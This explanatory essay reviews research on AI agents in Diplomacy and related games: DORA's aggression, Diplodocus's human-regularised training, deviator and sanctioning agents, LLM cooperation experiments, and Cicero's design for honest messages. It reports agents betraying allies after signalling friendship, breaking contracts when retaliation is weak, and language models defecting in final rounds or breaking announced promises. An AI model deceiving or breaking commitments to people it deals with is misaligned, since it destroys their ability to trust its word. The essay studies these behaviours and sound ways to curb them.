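The researchers first trained DORA on a popular two-player version of the game, France against Austria. It then played 26 games against five leading players, including the website's top-ranked player. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. This shows that an agent can learn superhuman Diplomacy tactics from the outcomes of games alone, at least when it has one opponent and no possible allies.

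A version of DORA trained separately for seven-player games did much worse when it played among agents it had not trained with. The table shows the average score of one agent among six copies of another. The "human-started agent" was trained much like DORA, but it started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-like one to propose orders during training.

| One agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
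|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% or 7.5% (separate training runs) |

DORA beat DipNet, but against six SearchBots it scored less than an equal share. Every other agent scored very poorly against six DORAs. In a later tournament, a retrained DORA played 50 games, each against six people. Its average score was 13%, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

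### Was DORA too aggressive, or did it follow different conventions?

Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) favour an explanation based on conventions. Two players who would both gain by attacking a third still have to settle which of them moves in and which gives support. Either arrangement works if both players expect it, just as driving on the left or the right works if everybody does the same. An agent that has learned one arrangement will fail among players used to the other, however good its tactics are.

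The best evidence that excessive aggression is not DORA's only problem is its performance against itself. The researchers trained DORA twice with different random seeds, then put one agent from one run among six from the other. The lone agent scored 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run it came from. DORA thus did worse among agents trained the same way than among six SearchBots. If its only problem were attacking too much, a lone DORA should have done about as well as each of its six equally aggressive neighbours. This assumes that the two runs produced about equally aggressive agents, which the researchers did not measure.

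More self-play made the human-started agent worse at playing with human-like agents. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. Either losing human conventions or becoming more aggressive could have caused this drop, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Expert reviews also suggest that DORA was too aggressive. After the tournament, three expert players each reviewed seven games by each of four agents without knowing which agent was which. One thought DORA picked fights in parts of the map where it had no reason to be. Another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. The third described a game in which DORA, playing France, attacked Italy when Italy was its only ally.

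In the same reviews, one expert thought that DORA made some good offers of support but misjudged what people were likely to do. As Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. The expert also thought that DORA did not allow for players taking revenge even when another move would be better.

The two explanations probably overlap, because how players respond to an attack is itself a convention. DORA's networks take in the current position, the previous one and the most recent orders. A copy of DORA therefore cannot respond to older attacks, and will work with a recent attacker again if that looks best. A person may spend the rest of the game on revenge. On this view, DORA was too aggressive for games with people because self-play gave it no chance to learn that an attack could provoke lasting retaliation. The failure between the two training runs needs a further explanation,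 such as mismatched support orders, since neither run had learned to expect such retaliation.

Counting first strikes would help show whether aggression causes a lone agent to do badly. If agents from the two runs attack equally often and a lone agent still does badly, aggression is not the cause.

### Training an agent to expect human neighbours

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tried to gain the strength of self-play without drifting away from human play. Their agent is called Diplodocus, and Meta used the same basic method in Cicero, its agent for press Diplomacy. In this human-regularised training, each player $i$ maximises

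$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' policies, and $u_i$ is the player's expected value under these policies. The policy $\tau_i$ comes from a network that imitates people. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if $\pi_i$ and $\tau_i$ are identical and grows as the player relies more on moves that people rarely make. The weight of the penalty for this divergence is $\lambda$.

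On each turn, the program finds a policy by repeated adjustment. In round $t$, it gives each possible action $a$ a probability

$$\pi_i^t(a) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right\},$$

where $Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average value of the action against the other players' orders in the earlier rounds. The symbol $\propto$ means that the program rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero over the rounds. Once it is negligible, the rule becomes much simpler:

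$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

The agent starts from the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that attacking a neighbour is worth 0.6 and holding 0.5, and that people in this position attack 10% of the time. The agent's odds of attacking are then $(0.1/0.9) \times e^{0.1/\lambda}$.

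| $\lambda$ | Factor $e^{0.1/\lambda}$ | How often the agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | more than 99.9% |

The penalty applies to unusual play, whether or not it is aggressive. If people usually attacked in some position, a large $\lambda$ would push the agent towards attacking there, even if holding were slightly better. People also betray each other in Diplomacy, so an agent that stays close to human play will sometimes do so too.

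In actual games, the human model has little influence on Diplodocus's own orders after the first turn, which it chooses with $\lambda = 0.0001$. An attack then has to be worth only 0.001 more than holding to get the factor of 22,000. The human model has more influence on how Diplodocus predicts other players' orders. For these predictions, it draws each player's $\lambda$ at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, which allows for both calculating players and more typically human ones. Its value network also learned from games between players with a mixture of high and low $\lambda$. Diplodocus is therefore close to a pure reward maximiser, but it trained among more human-like neighbours than DORA did.

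The tournament included two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different values of $\lambda$ (0.01 and 0.1 for "High", 0.0001 and 0.1 for "Low"). It also included BRBot, which learned a best response to people by maximising its own score, with no penalty, against six players that only imitated humans. Each agent played 50 games, always as the only agent among six people.

| Agent | Players it met in training | Average score | Rank |
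|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies of itself, all with a penalty for unusual play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but with a much weaker penalty for some | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Copies of itself, with no penalty | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the differences among the top three agents could easily be due to chance. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to explain by chance.

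Neither BRBot nor DORA was penalised for straying from human play, but expert reviewers described their behaviour very differently. DORA picked fights, while BRBot "hyperactively" signalled to all its neighbours that it wanted to work with them, according to one expert, but was still inclined to stab when it had the chance. The expert considered the signals superficial and unlikely to work repeatedly. BRBot, unlike DORA, started from a network that imitates people, so some of the friendly signals may be left over from imitation. BRBot may also have learned from reward to send them because human-like players respond to them.

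All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, but their reviews were mixed. One praised Diplodocus-High for letting weak allies survive when it could easily have taken their centres, but thought that in other games it tried to fight everybody. Another said it seemed to be "very much in it for itself". This second expert rated Diplodocus-Low as exceptional, but noticed that it appeared to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes undoing its own work before it had gained anything from a partnership. A different expert rated Diplodocus-Low as very weak. Because the experts disagreed so much and each had only seven games per agent to judge from, their reviews are only a rough guide to how aggressive each agent was.

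Newer work has brought language models to the same kind of decision: *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes one for strategic decision-making in Diplomacy.

### The neighbour who signalled friendship and then attacked

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalled being betrayed by the no-press agent Diplodocus in an account collected by Dharna and colleagues. Zijlstra was playing Austria and Diplodocus was playing Italy. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early on, which players often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which Zijlstra took as a friendly sign, and repeatedly supported his units in place when this had no tactical purpose. After Zijlstra began to work with it and left himself a little open, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

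By the definition used here, this was a betrayal, since the two had begun to cooperate and Diplodocus then attacked. The account establishes that human-regularised training does not rule out such behaviour. It does not establish that Diplodocus offered friendship in order to attack later. Diplodocus searches only one turn ahead and works out its orders afresh every turn, so it had no stored plan to deceive Austria. At least three explanations fit what Zijlstra saw:

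- The value network had learned that positions after friendly signals tend to turn out well, partly because neighbours lower their guard. Reward would then have taught a kind of trap, like the multi-move traps in tic-tac-toe.
- Supporting Austria was the best move on the earlier turns and attacking was the best move later, with no connection between the two decisions.
- People often play this way, and Diplodocus picked up the pattern from human games.

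Researchers with access to the agent could test these explanations. They could give the value network the same position with and without the earlier support orders, to see whether the friendly signals raise its estimate of Italy's prospects. They could also check how often the imitation network would attack Austria at the same point in the game. If it would nearly always attack, there is little reason to attribute the betrayal to reinforcement learning.

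It is also unclear how common this behaviour was. Dharna and colleagues were collecting surprising stories, and they would probably have left out a game in which Diplodocus supported Austria for ten years and never attacked. To estimate a rate of betrayal, one would need to count all the partnerships Diplodocus formed and how many it broke, and compare this with how often people in similar positions break theirs.

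Zijlstra's other examples are harder to explain as imitation, because experienced players usually avoid what Diplodocus did. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland to push into other areas, so it could no longer build units, which a power can do only in its home centres. It later recovered and finished in a very strong position. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it opened by building fleets and sending them to attack Scandinavia. This was close to all-or-nothing, since fleets are little use for defending Germany and the plan depended on France leaving the western border alone. According to Zijlstra, most French players did so because they did not see a naval Germany as a threat. The opening was thus both an attack on one neighbour and a strong offer of alliance to France.

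Dharna and colleagues read these stories as a difference in attitudes to risk. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most on average, whereas people often give extra weight to the worst that could happen. Zijlstra's reaction supports this. He suspects that experienced players, himself included, would score better on average with the German opening, but he does not play it in full because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. An agent that maximises its average score has no such reluctance, so it may attack where a person with the same goals and information would hold back.

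## How much does an agent gain by breaking its agreements?

Zijlstra's account of Diplodocus depends on how one player read a series of support orders. Neighbours in no-press Diplomacy cannot talk, so they never settle exactly what they have agreed. This makes it hard to count betrayals or measure how much the betrayer gains. Kramár and colleagues made both possible by giving no-press agents a way to sign contracts. They then built some agents that break contracts and others that punish agents for breaking them, and compared how often each kind won.

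### How the agents make deals

All of these agents use the same frozen networks from Anthony and colleagues' work. One network proposes orders and another estimates each player's chance of winning. The kinds of agent therefore differ only in the procedures researchers wrote for negotiating and for choosing orders after a deal.

A contract restricts the orders two players may give in the coming turn and then lapses. In one of the researchers' examples, Red may not move its unit from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move another from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move a unit from Brest to Gascony. Both can do what they like with their other units.

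The researchers tested two ways of reaching a contract. Under the *Mutual Proposal* protocol, the only possible contract is one turn of peace, which also protects each side's undefended supply centres. An agent can offer peace to any number of players, and a contract takes effect when both sides offer it. To decide, the agent simulates the next turn twice, once with both players restricted to peaceful orders and once with both free. It offers peace only if its estimated chance of winning is higher in the peaceful version.

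Under the *Propose-Choose* protocol, a contract fixes every order both players will give. Each agent may propose one contract to each other player. It then picks one of the contracts it has proposed or received, and a deal exists only if the other party picks the same one. Each agent can therefore have only one partner per turn, and a greedy proposal is likely to lose to a rival's better offer.

To find proposals that the other side might accept, agents use the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory for choosing among possible deals. Let $d_i$ and $d_j$ be the two players' chances of winning under a deal, and $d_i^0$ and $d_j^0$ their chances without one. The rule selects the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

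$$(d_i - d_i^0)\,(d_j - d_j^0)$$

In an invented example, France and Germany each have a 14% chance without a deal. One contract would raise France to 24% and Germany to 15%, so the product of their gains is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. Another would raise them to 19% and 18%, for a product of 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. The rule picks the second, more even contract because its product is larger, although the first adds more in total.

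There are too many possible contracts to check, so an agent samples promising orders for both sides and compares combinations of them. A player that turns down France might sign with Italy instead, so the agent also simulates a round of bargaining among all seven players and adjusts each one's no-deal value to reflect the best deal it could get elsewhere.

### What negotiating is worth

In the first experiment, the agents could not break contracts. The researchers mixed one to six negotiating agents with silent ones that used the same networks, and measured win rates over 10,000 games. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game, since each had more possible partners.

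The difference between the protocols probably comes from what the contracts let two players do together. Agreeing to peace spares them some losses, while a contract that lists every order also lets them coordinate support for each other's units, which is hard to do without negotiating. Many of these joint plans are presumably attacks on other players. The negotiators' extra wins come at the expense of the silent players, so the experiment shows that agents gain from cooperating in pairs, but it doesn't show that negotiation makes the game as a whole more peaceful.

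### What breaking a contract is worth

The researchers next added deviators, which negotiate exactly as the honest agents do but may then break the contract.

A *Simple Deviator* ignores its contract when choosing orders, so some of its orders will comply only by accident. A *Conditional Deviator* assumes that its partner will keep the contract, finds its own best orders with and without the contract's restrictions, and breaks the contract whenever the unrestricted orders look even slightly better. For example, if a contract requires France to move its army from Paris to Picardy, a German Conditional Deviator with an army in Burgundy can expect Paris to be empty and move in.

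Simple Deviators won clearly more often than the honest negotiators. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

The gain from betrayal is large, but the victims in this experiment were unusually easy to exploit. The honest negotiators treat every contract as binding, no matter how often the other side has broken its word, so a deviator can cheat the same neighbour turn after turn. Few human players would put up with this for long. The result is best read as the value of betrayal when it doesn't affect the betrayer's later deals.

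### Refusing to deal, and hitting back

Kramár and colleagues tried two kinds of defender. Both negotiate honestly until another player breaks a contract with them, and then treat that player differently for the rest of the game. A *Binary Negotiator* stops making deals with the violator. A *Sanctioning Agent*, which Bachrach and Kramár (2022) call "an opponent with a grudge" in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, also tries to make the violator lose.

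Normally an agent picks the orders that give it the highest estimated chance of winning, $V_i$. After player $j$ has broken a contract with it, a Sanctioning Agent instead picks the orders with the highest value of

$$V_i - \alpha V_j,$$

where $V_j$ is the violator's chance of winning and $\alpha$ sets how much the agent cares about lowering it. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent ignores the offence. The experiments used $\alpha = 1$, so that taking one percentage point from the violator counts as much as gaining one.

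Suppose a Sanctioning Agent has to choose between two moves (again with invented numbers):

| Move | Own chance of winning | Violator's chance | Score with $\alpha = 0$ | Score with $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Attack the violator | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

An agent that considers only its own chances carries on as before. The Sanctioning Agent attacks, which lowers its own chances by two percentage points and the violator's by 15. In this example, any $\alpha$ above about 0.13 would make it attack.

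Binary Negotiators substantially reduced the deviators' advantage, although deviators could still have an advantage when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning worked better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did. Defenders are also at no disadvantage among honest players, because they behave just like ordinary negotiators until someone breaks an agreement with them.

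Conditional Deviators do badly here partly because they don't anticipate punishment. They judge a move by simulating one turn and evaluating the resulting position with the value network. That network was trained on games without contracts, so its estimates don't account for a neighbour who is now set on retaliating. A Conditional Deviator therefore breaks contracts early, for small gains, and is punished for the rest of the game. SearchBot and DORA also seem to have failed to account for retaliation.

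### An agent that chooses its moment

The researchers also built a smarter deviator, the *Learned Deviator*, which waits to betray other players until it can benefit from doing so. It keeps all its contracts until a turn meets two conditions, then plays as a Conditional Deviator from then on.

One condition is that the immediate gain from breaking the contract, $\phi$, exceeds a threshold. $\phi$ is the agent's estimated chance of winning with its best orders, minus its estimated chance with the best orders that respect its contracts. If these chances are 55% and 45%, then $\phi = 0.10$.

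The other condition is that $\psi$, a measure of how much the agent has to fear from retaliation, is below a threshold. Let $V_i$ be the agent's own chance of winning after the betrayal, and $V_j$ that of its strongest contract partner. Then

$$\psi = \min(V_j,\ 1 - V_i - V_j).$$

This number is small in two different situations. If the agent has a 55% chance and its strongest partner has 10%, then $\psi = 0.10$ because the partner is too weak to do much harm. If the agent has 50% and the partner has 40%, $\psi$ is again 0.10, this time because the other five players have only 10% between them. The game is then mainly a contest between the agent and its partner, who would be trying to bring the agent down anyway.

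The researchers tested a grid of threshold values, playing more than 40,000 games for each combination with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents. These are the results for the best settings:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
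| Games won, among those with a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |

The 1.7% is a relative figure. If every game has a single winner, the Learned Deviator won about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent won about 14.3%. A Learned Deviator that never met its two conditions would play exactly like the other six agents and win one game in seven, or 14.3%. The option to betray therefore raised its win rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

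Even the 1.7% gain may be an overestimate. With 40,000 games, the standard error of the ratio between the two win rates is about 1.4%, so a gain that small is hard to distinguish from luck. The best of many settings also tends to look better than it really is.

The Learned Deviator breaks a contract only when the expected gain is large and the risk is small, and by then it is often already winning. It would have won many of those games without betrayal, so its 53% win rate in games with a betrayal doesn't mean that betrayal raised its chances from 14% to 53%.

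### What reward chose and what the designers chose

Whether breaking contracts helped an agent win depended on the other agents. Breaking them freely doubled or tripled its wins when the others never responded to a broken contract, but when the others held grudges, the agent won most often with settings that made it keep nearly every contract. This is good evidence that rewarding an agent for winning does not by itself determine whether betrayal is worthwhile.

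It is weaker evidence about what agents learn to do, because the researchers programmed the option to deviate. The Learned Deviator learned only by searching over two numbers.

The Learned Deviator keeps its promises for a long time and then breaks one late in the game, as people sometimes do. Kramár and colleagues find this "striking", but it is less remarkable than it might seem, because they designed the agent to wait for a large gain and a weak response. The search set only the thresholds for how large and how weak. Nobody tuned those thresholds to match human games, so the agent is unlikely to be simply imitating people. The researchers suggest that the similarity comes from the game, whose design makes it profitable to break an agreement when the victim can do little about it.

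The networks were frozen, so the gain might differ from 1.7% if the agents could keep learning. A deviator might gain more by learning to use contracts to lure a neighbour's units away from home over several turns, but it might gain less if its neighbours learned to guard their centres late in the game. Hughes and colleagues let their agents learn both to make contracts and to keep them, but in much smaller games and with a penalty imposed by the rules rather than by other players.

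A weakness of punishment by other players is that each agent would prefer somebody else to do it. In the invented example above, the Sanctioning Agent's attack lowers its own chance by two points and the violator's by 15, while the other five players do nothing and gain 17 points between them. The researchers looked at whether Sanctioning Agents would have reason to stop punishing, or to start breaking contracts themselves, and concluded that a population of them is only close to an equilibrium. If all seven agents kept learning, cooperation could slowly erode.

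The 99.8% figure also measures honesty rather than peacefulness. The researchers counted broken contracts, and under Mutual Proposal an agent can decline to offer a neighbour peace and then attack without breaking one.

These agents exchange formal contracts rather than messages. Later work looks for broken promises in ordinary language. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) develops tools for detecting deception and betrayal in Diplomacy and applies them to Cicero, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) counts the promises that language models break.

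### Why betrayal comes late

The later an agent breaks a contract, the less its victim's retaliation can hurt it, because fewer turns remain. Suppose, as an invented example, that breaking a contract immediately raises an agent's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and that the victim's retaliation then lowers it by 0.25 points per turn. With 60 turns left, the agent would lose 15 points to gain 5, but with fewer than 20 turns left, it would gain overall. The same pattern holds whenever punishment takes time.

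If everybody knows which round is the last, two players who care only about their own scores will betray each other in every round. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the final round, so both betray then. In the round before, both expect betrayal next whatever they do, so they have no future cooperation to protect and betray there too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

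Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove a result of this kind for a game in which a donor can pay a cost $c$ to give another player a larger benefit $b$. With a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for nobody ever to give, even if everyone can see everyone's past behaviour. (An equilibrium here is a set of strategies that no player could profitably abandon at any point in the game.) If the game never ends and the record is public, giving can last as long as

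$$\gamma \geq \frac{c}{b},$$

where $\gamma$ is how much a reward one round later is worth compared with a reward now. Donors and recipients swap roles every round. A donor who gives pays $c$ now and keeps the good name that earns it $b$ next round, which is worth $\gamma b$ today, so giving is worthwhile if $\gamma b$ is at least $c$.

Diplomacy falls between these cases. It usually has no fixed last turn, so backward induction has no definite starting point. But the game ends when somebody reaches 18 centres, and all the players can see when that is getting close. Two allies who both want to win outright would also each rather be the one who breaks the alliance.

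The Learned Deviator doesn't reason about any of this. It betrays late because the positions that meet both of its thresholds tend to occur late, when a single move can decide the game and some of its partners have become too weak to retaliate. Neither threshold refers to the turn number, so it would betray early if such a position occurred early.

Later experiments with language models test the effect of a known ending more directly. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told them the number of rounds. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated.

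| Model | Before the last round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 99–100% in round 1 | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | Below 2.7% in every round | Below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like the Learned Deviator, cooperating as long as the other player could respond and defecting once it couldn't. Affonso compares this with an explanation by the economist David Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player builds a reputation for cooperating to keep the opponent cooperating, then exploits it by defecting at the end. Human players in similar experiments typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round.

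Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time when nobody could punish it, so a known ending doesn't force betrayal. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may just not apply backward induction to these decisions. The experiment also can't show where these habits came from, because the Prisoner's Dilemma is among the most discussed games and a language model may have read about last-round defection many times.

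*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives some indication of how models behave when they do not know which round is the last. It describes a Prisoner's Dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds, though the instructions did not tell the players this. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. A proper test would compare the same models under instructions that state the game's length and instructions that do not.

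An uncertain ending does little to discourage betrayal if the end is probably close. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), one version of the game had a 75% chance of ending after every round. The short horizon was mentioned in 146 of the 148 Gemini explanations on which the coders agreed, but in only 3 of 10 from OpenAI's model. OpenAI's model kept trying to build trust, though it would rarely have time to benefit from it, and its results suffered badly.

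### Would repeated games or reputation help?

Kramár and colleagues suggest that agents might stay more cooperative if they played many games against the same opponents, or if they had reputations. In their experiments, agents remember nothing from earlier games. Within a game, only the player whose contract was broken responds, so a deviator that has cheated Austria can still make deals with Turkey as before.

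If the same seven agents remembered earlier games, late betrayal would probably stop being worthwhile. The Learned Deviator's advantage is about 0.2 percentage points per game, so if its neighbours' distrust lowered its chance of winning the next game by one percentage point, that would cancel the gain from about five games. The agents would have to be unsure which game was the last, or late betrayal would become worthwhile again in that game.

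*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such remedies, using six language models told to maximise their own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which selfish play leaves everybody worse off. The scores below run from 0, when everybody defects, to 1, when everybody cooperates.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single game with no remedy | 0.07 |
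| New partners each round, with a record of their own past and their former partners' | 0.23 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their own past only | 0.32 |
| The same partner each round | 0.59 |
| A neutral mediator that can play on the players' behalf | 0.70 |
| Enforced contracts that shift payments between players | 0.80 |

In the repeated conditions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so no player knew which round would be the last. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each remedy can in theory support full cooperation among selfish players, though for reputation the proof assumes the fuller record. In practice, reputation did much worse than playing the same partner again, and giving the models the fuller record seemed to make the results worse. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners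 who had no record.

The best remedy isn't available in Diplomacy, where nobody enforces contracts, but repetition is. With repetition, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 when the researchers let models that scored well become more common over 1,000 simulated steps. This is the opposite of the erosion that Kramár and colleagues feared, but the simulation only changed how common each model was. No model learned anything new, such as how to cheat without being caught.

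Reputation may work better when agents can explain what happened. Zhu and colleagues let the recipient in their donation game broadcast a message about the donor, and language-model agents gradually shut out persistent defectors. In Diplomacy, Turkey could learn about Austria's broken contract from such messages. Players would also have a new way to lie, although Zhu and colleagues report that their agents could check gossip against their own experience.

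The length of a punishment also matters. Sanctioning Agents never forgive, so their threat is strong, but a violator has no reason to behave well afterwards. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which one player was made to defect in round 6 and back down in round 7. The other agent retaliated, then returned to cooperating as soon as its opponent did.

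However, repeated play does not reliably make agents keep their word. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language models play ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent planned privately, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. In a game where five diners split a restaurant bill equally, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word every time in the first round, 6% of the time in the second and 12–28% of the time after that. GPT-5.2 broke its word 90–100% of the time throughout. In a game where one player has to pay a cost or everybody loses, GPT-5.2 broke its word more often with repetition, from 10% of the time in the first round to 33–38% by the fifth.

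Breaking an announcement does not always do harm. In the bill-splitting game, groups made up entirely of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick agents broke their word 98.4% of the time, but they did so by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which left everybody better off. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke their word almost as often, but they ordered the expensive meal and ended up worse off than the Llama agents. Honest announcements do not guarantee cooperation either. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT agents, both at first promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive meal and ordering it, so nearly all of their announcements were true and their trust in each other had risen.

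## How was Cicero built to be honest?

In Shi and colleagues' games, language models could announce one action and take another because nothing required the two to match. Meta's Cicero, an agent for press Diplomacy, plans its orders first and then writes messages based on that plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero as the first AI agent to play the game at a human level.

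A Diplomacy player can be honest in at least three ways: by saying what it currently plans to do, by keeping its past promises, and by not misleading others through omission. Suppose Italy tells Austria in spring that it will stay out of Trieste all year, and means it. In autumn Italy sees an opening and marches in without warning Austria. Italy stated its plan truthfully, but it broke a promise and let Austria keep believing something false. *Lying and deception in games*, an article on game theory, distinguishes lying, which depends on a message's accepted meaning, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it, so a player can deceive without lying.

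Cicero's designers built it to send messages that match its current plans. They gave it only a weak tendency to keep promises, and one of its filters makes it more likely to withhold information that would hurt its position if revealed.

Cicero did not learn to be honest from reward. Its planner learned through self-play, but the training games contained no messages because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. The language model learned by imitating people. Cicero therefore shows what designers can impose on an agent that plays to score, but not whether an agent would learn to be honest from reward alone.

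### From the board to a message

In an example from the researchers, Cicero is playing France and is stuck in a fight with England. Cicero proposes that they call off the fight, and England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic.

Cicero first predicts what every player will do. A network trained to imitate people uses the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations to estimate how likely each set of orders is. Cicero would be easy to deceive if it relied on imitation alone. In one test position, the network gave a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had never agreed to this, the network gave Belgium an 85% chance. People usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the network treated the message as evidence of one.

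The planner corrects for this by also factoring in how much each player would gain from its orders, using the same kind of human-regularised calculation as Diplodocus. If England promised something that would be very bad for England, the planner would rate that promise as less likely to be kept. Cicero has no separate system for detecting lies in other players' messages. It makes a separate prediction for each of the other six players, because conversations are private and England can't react to what Cicero told Germany.

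Cicero then chooses its own orders. In the example, it predicts that England will retreat about 85% of the time, so it withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England instead replies that it can't trust France, Cicero expects an attack and sends the fleet against Edinburgh. If England demands that France also give up its positions in Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves its armies in place.

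The planner passes the language model an *intent*, which contains Cicero's planned orders, a set of orders for the player receiving the message, and a short guess at what both players will do next. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write a message requesting it.

When Cicero suggests orders to a partner, it considers only those that are fairly likely according to both its own prediction and a network trained on what people talk about in such conversations. From these it picks the orders that are best for itself. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one plausible move would give England an expected score of 20% and Cicero 16%, while another would give England 18% and Cicero 19%. Cicero would suggest the second. Its advice often helps the partner too, because the planner treats people as more likely to make moves that benefit them.

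The language model generates several candidate messages, and filters remove those that seem nonsensical, inconsistent with Cicero's plan, rude or strategically harmful. Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest plan at the end of the turn.

### Teaching a language model to state its real plan

Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After training on text from the internet, it learned to imitate 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online Diplomacy games. To make it write from a plan, the researchers had to label each message with the plan behind it.

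The orders that players actually gave would have been poor labels, because people lie and change their minds. For example, Germany might tell France that it will stay out of Burgundy and then attack Burgundy anyway. If the attack were the label, the model would learn to lie by saying that it will stay out of Burgundy when it plans to attack.

The researchers instead trained another network to predict the orders that a conversation implied, and used its predictions as labels. Germany's message would be labeled with orders that keep Germany out of Burgundy. The lie stays in the training data, but the model learns to write such a message when the plan is to stay out.

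The labelling network had to learn from games in which people mostly did what they said, so the researchers estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. When labelling a message, they hid everything that came after it and added short notes in which both players confirmed their orders, so that the network would treat those orders as settled. On 194 hand-labelled messages, the network's predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version. Removing the suspicious turns accounted for the last four percentage points of that improvement.

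During play, Cicero gives the language model its real plan. The developers confirmed this while answering questions on Reddit in December 2022, writing from the account MetaAI_Official that Cicero "always inputs the action it actually intends to take".

This made messages more truthful, but not perfectly so. Two expert players judged messages for 126 positions, before any filtering:

| What the language model received | Messages consistent with the plan | Messages consistent with the board |
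|---|---|---|
| Past conversation only | 76% | 62% |
| Conversation and board | 83% | 84% |
| Conversation, board and intent (Cicero) | 93% | 87% |

About one message in 14 still conflicted with Cicero's plan. The experts were part of the research team and had picked positions they found interesting, so the rate in ordinary play may differ.

This model has especially great difficulty producing honest messages when Cicero plans an attack. People rarely warn the player they are about to attack, so the training data contains few examples of truthful messages about hostile plans.

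### Catching messages that contradict the plan

One filter is meant to catch false statements about Cicero's plans. For each candidate message, it estimates how likely Cicero's planned orders would seem before and after the message. Suppose Cicero plans to enter Burgundy, which seems 40% likely from the conversation so far. If a promise to stay out would lower this to 10%, the filter rejects the message.

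The researchers set the filter's threshold using 1,013 messages from games with an early version of Cicero, 20 of which contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) and also removed 24% of the other messages. This reduced contradictions from about 2% of all messages to about 0.9% of those that remained. Because the sample had only 20 contradictions, the 65% figure is very uncertain, and the filter might do worse on new messages.

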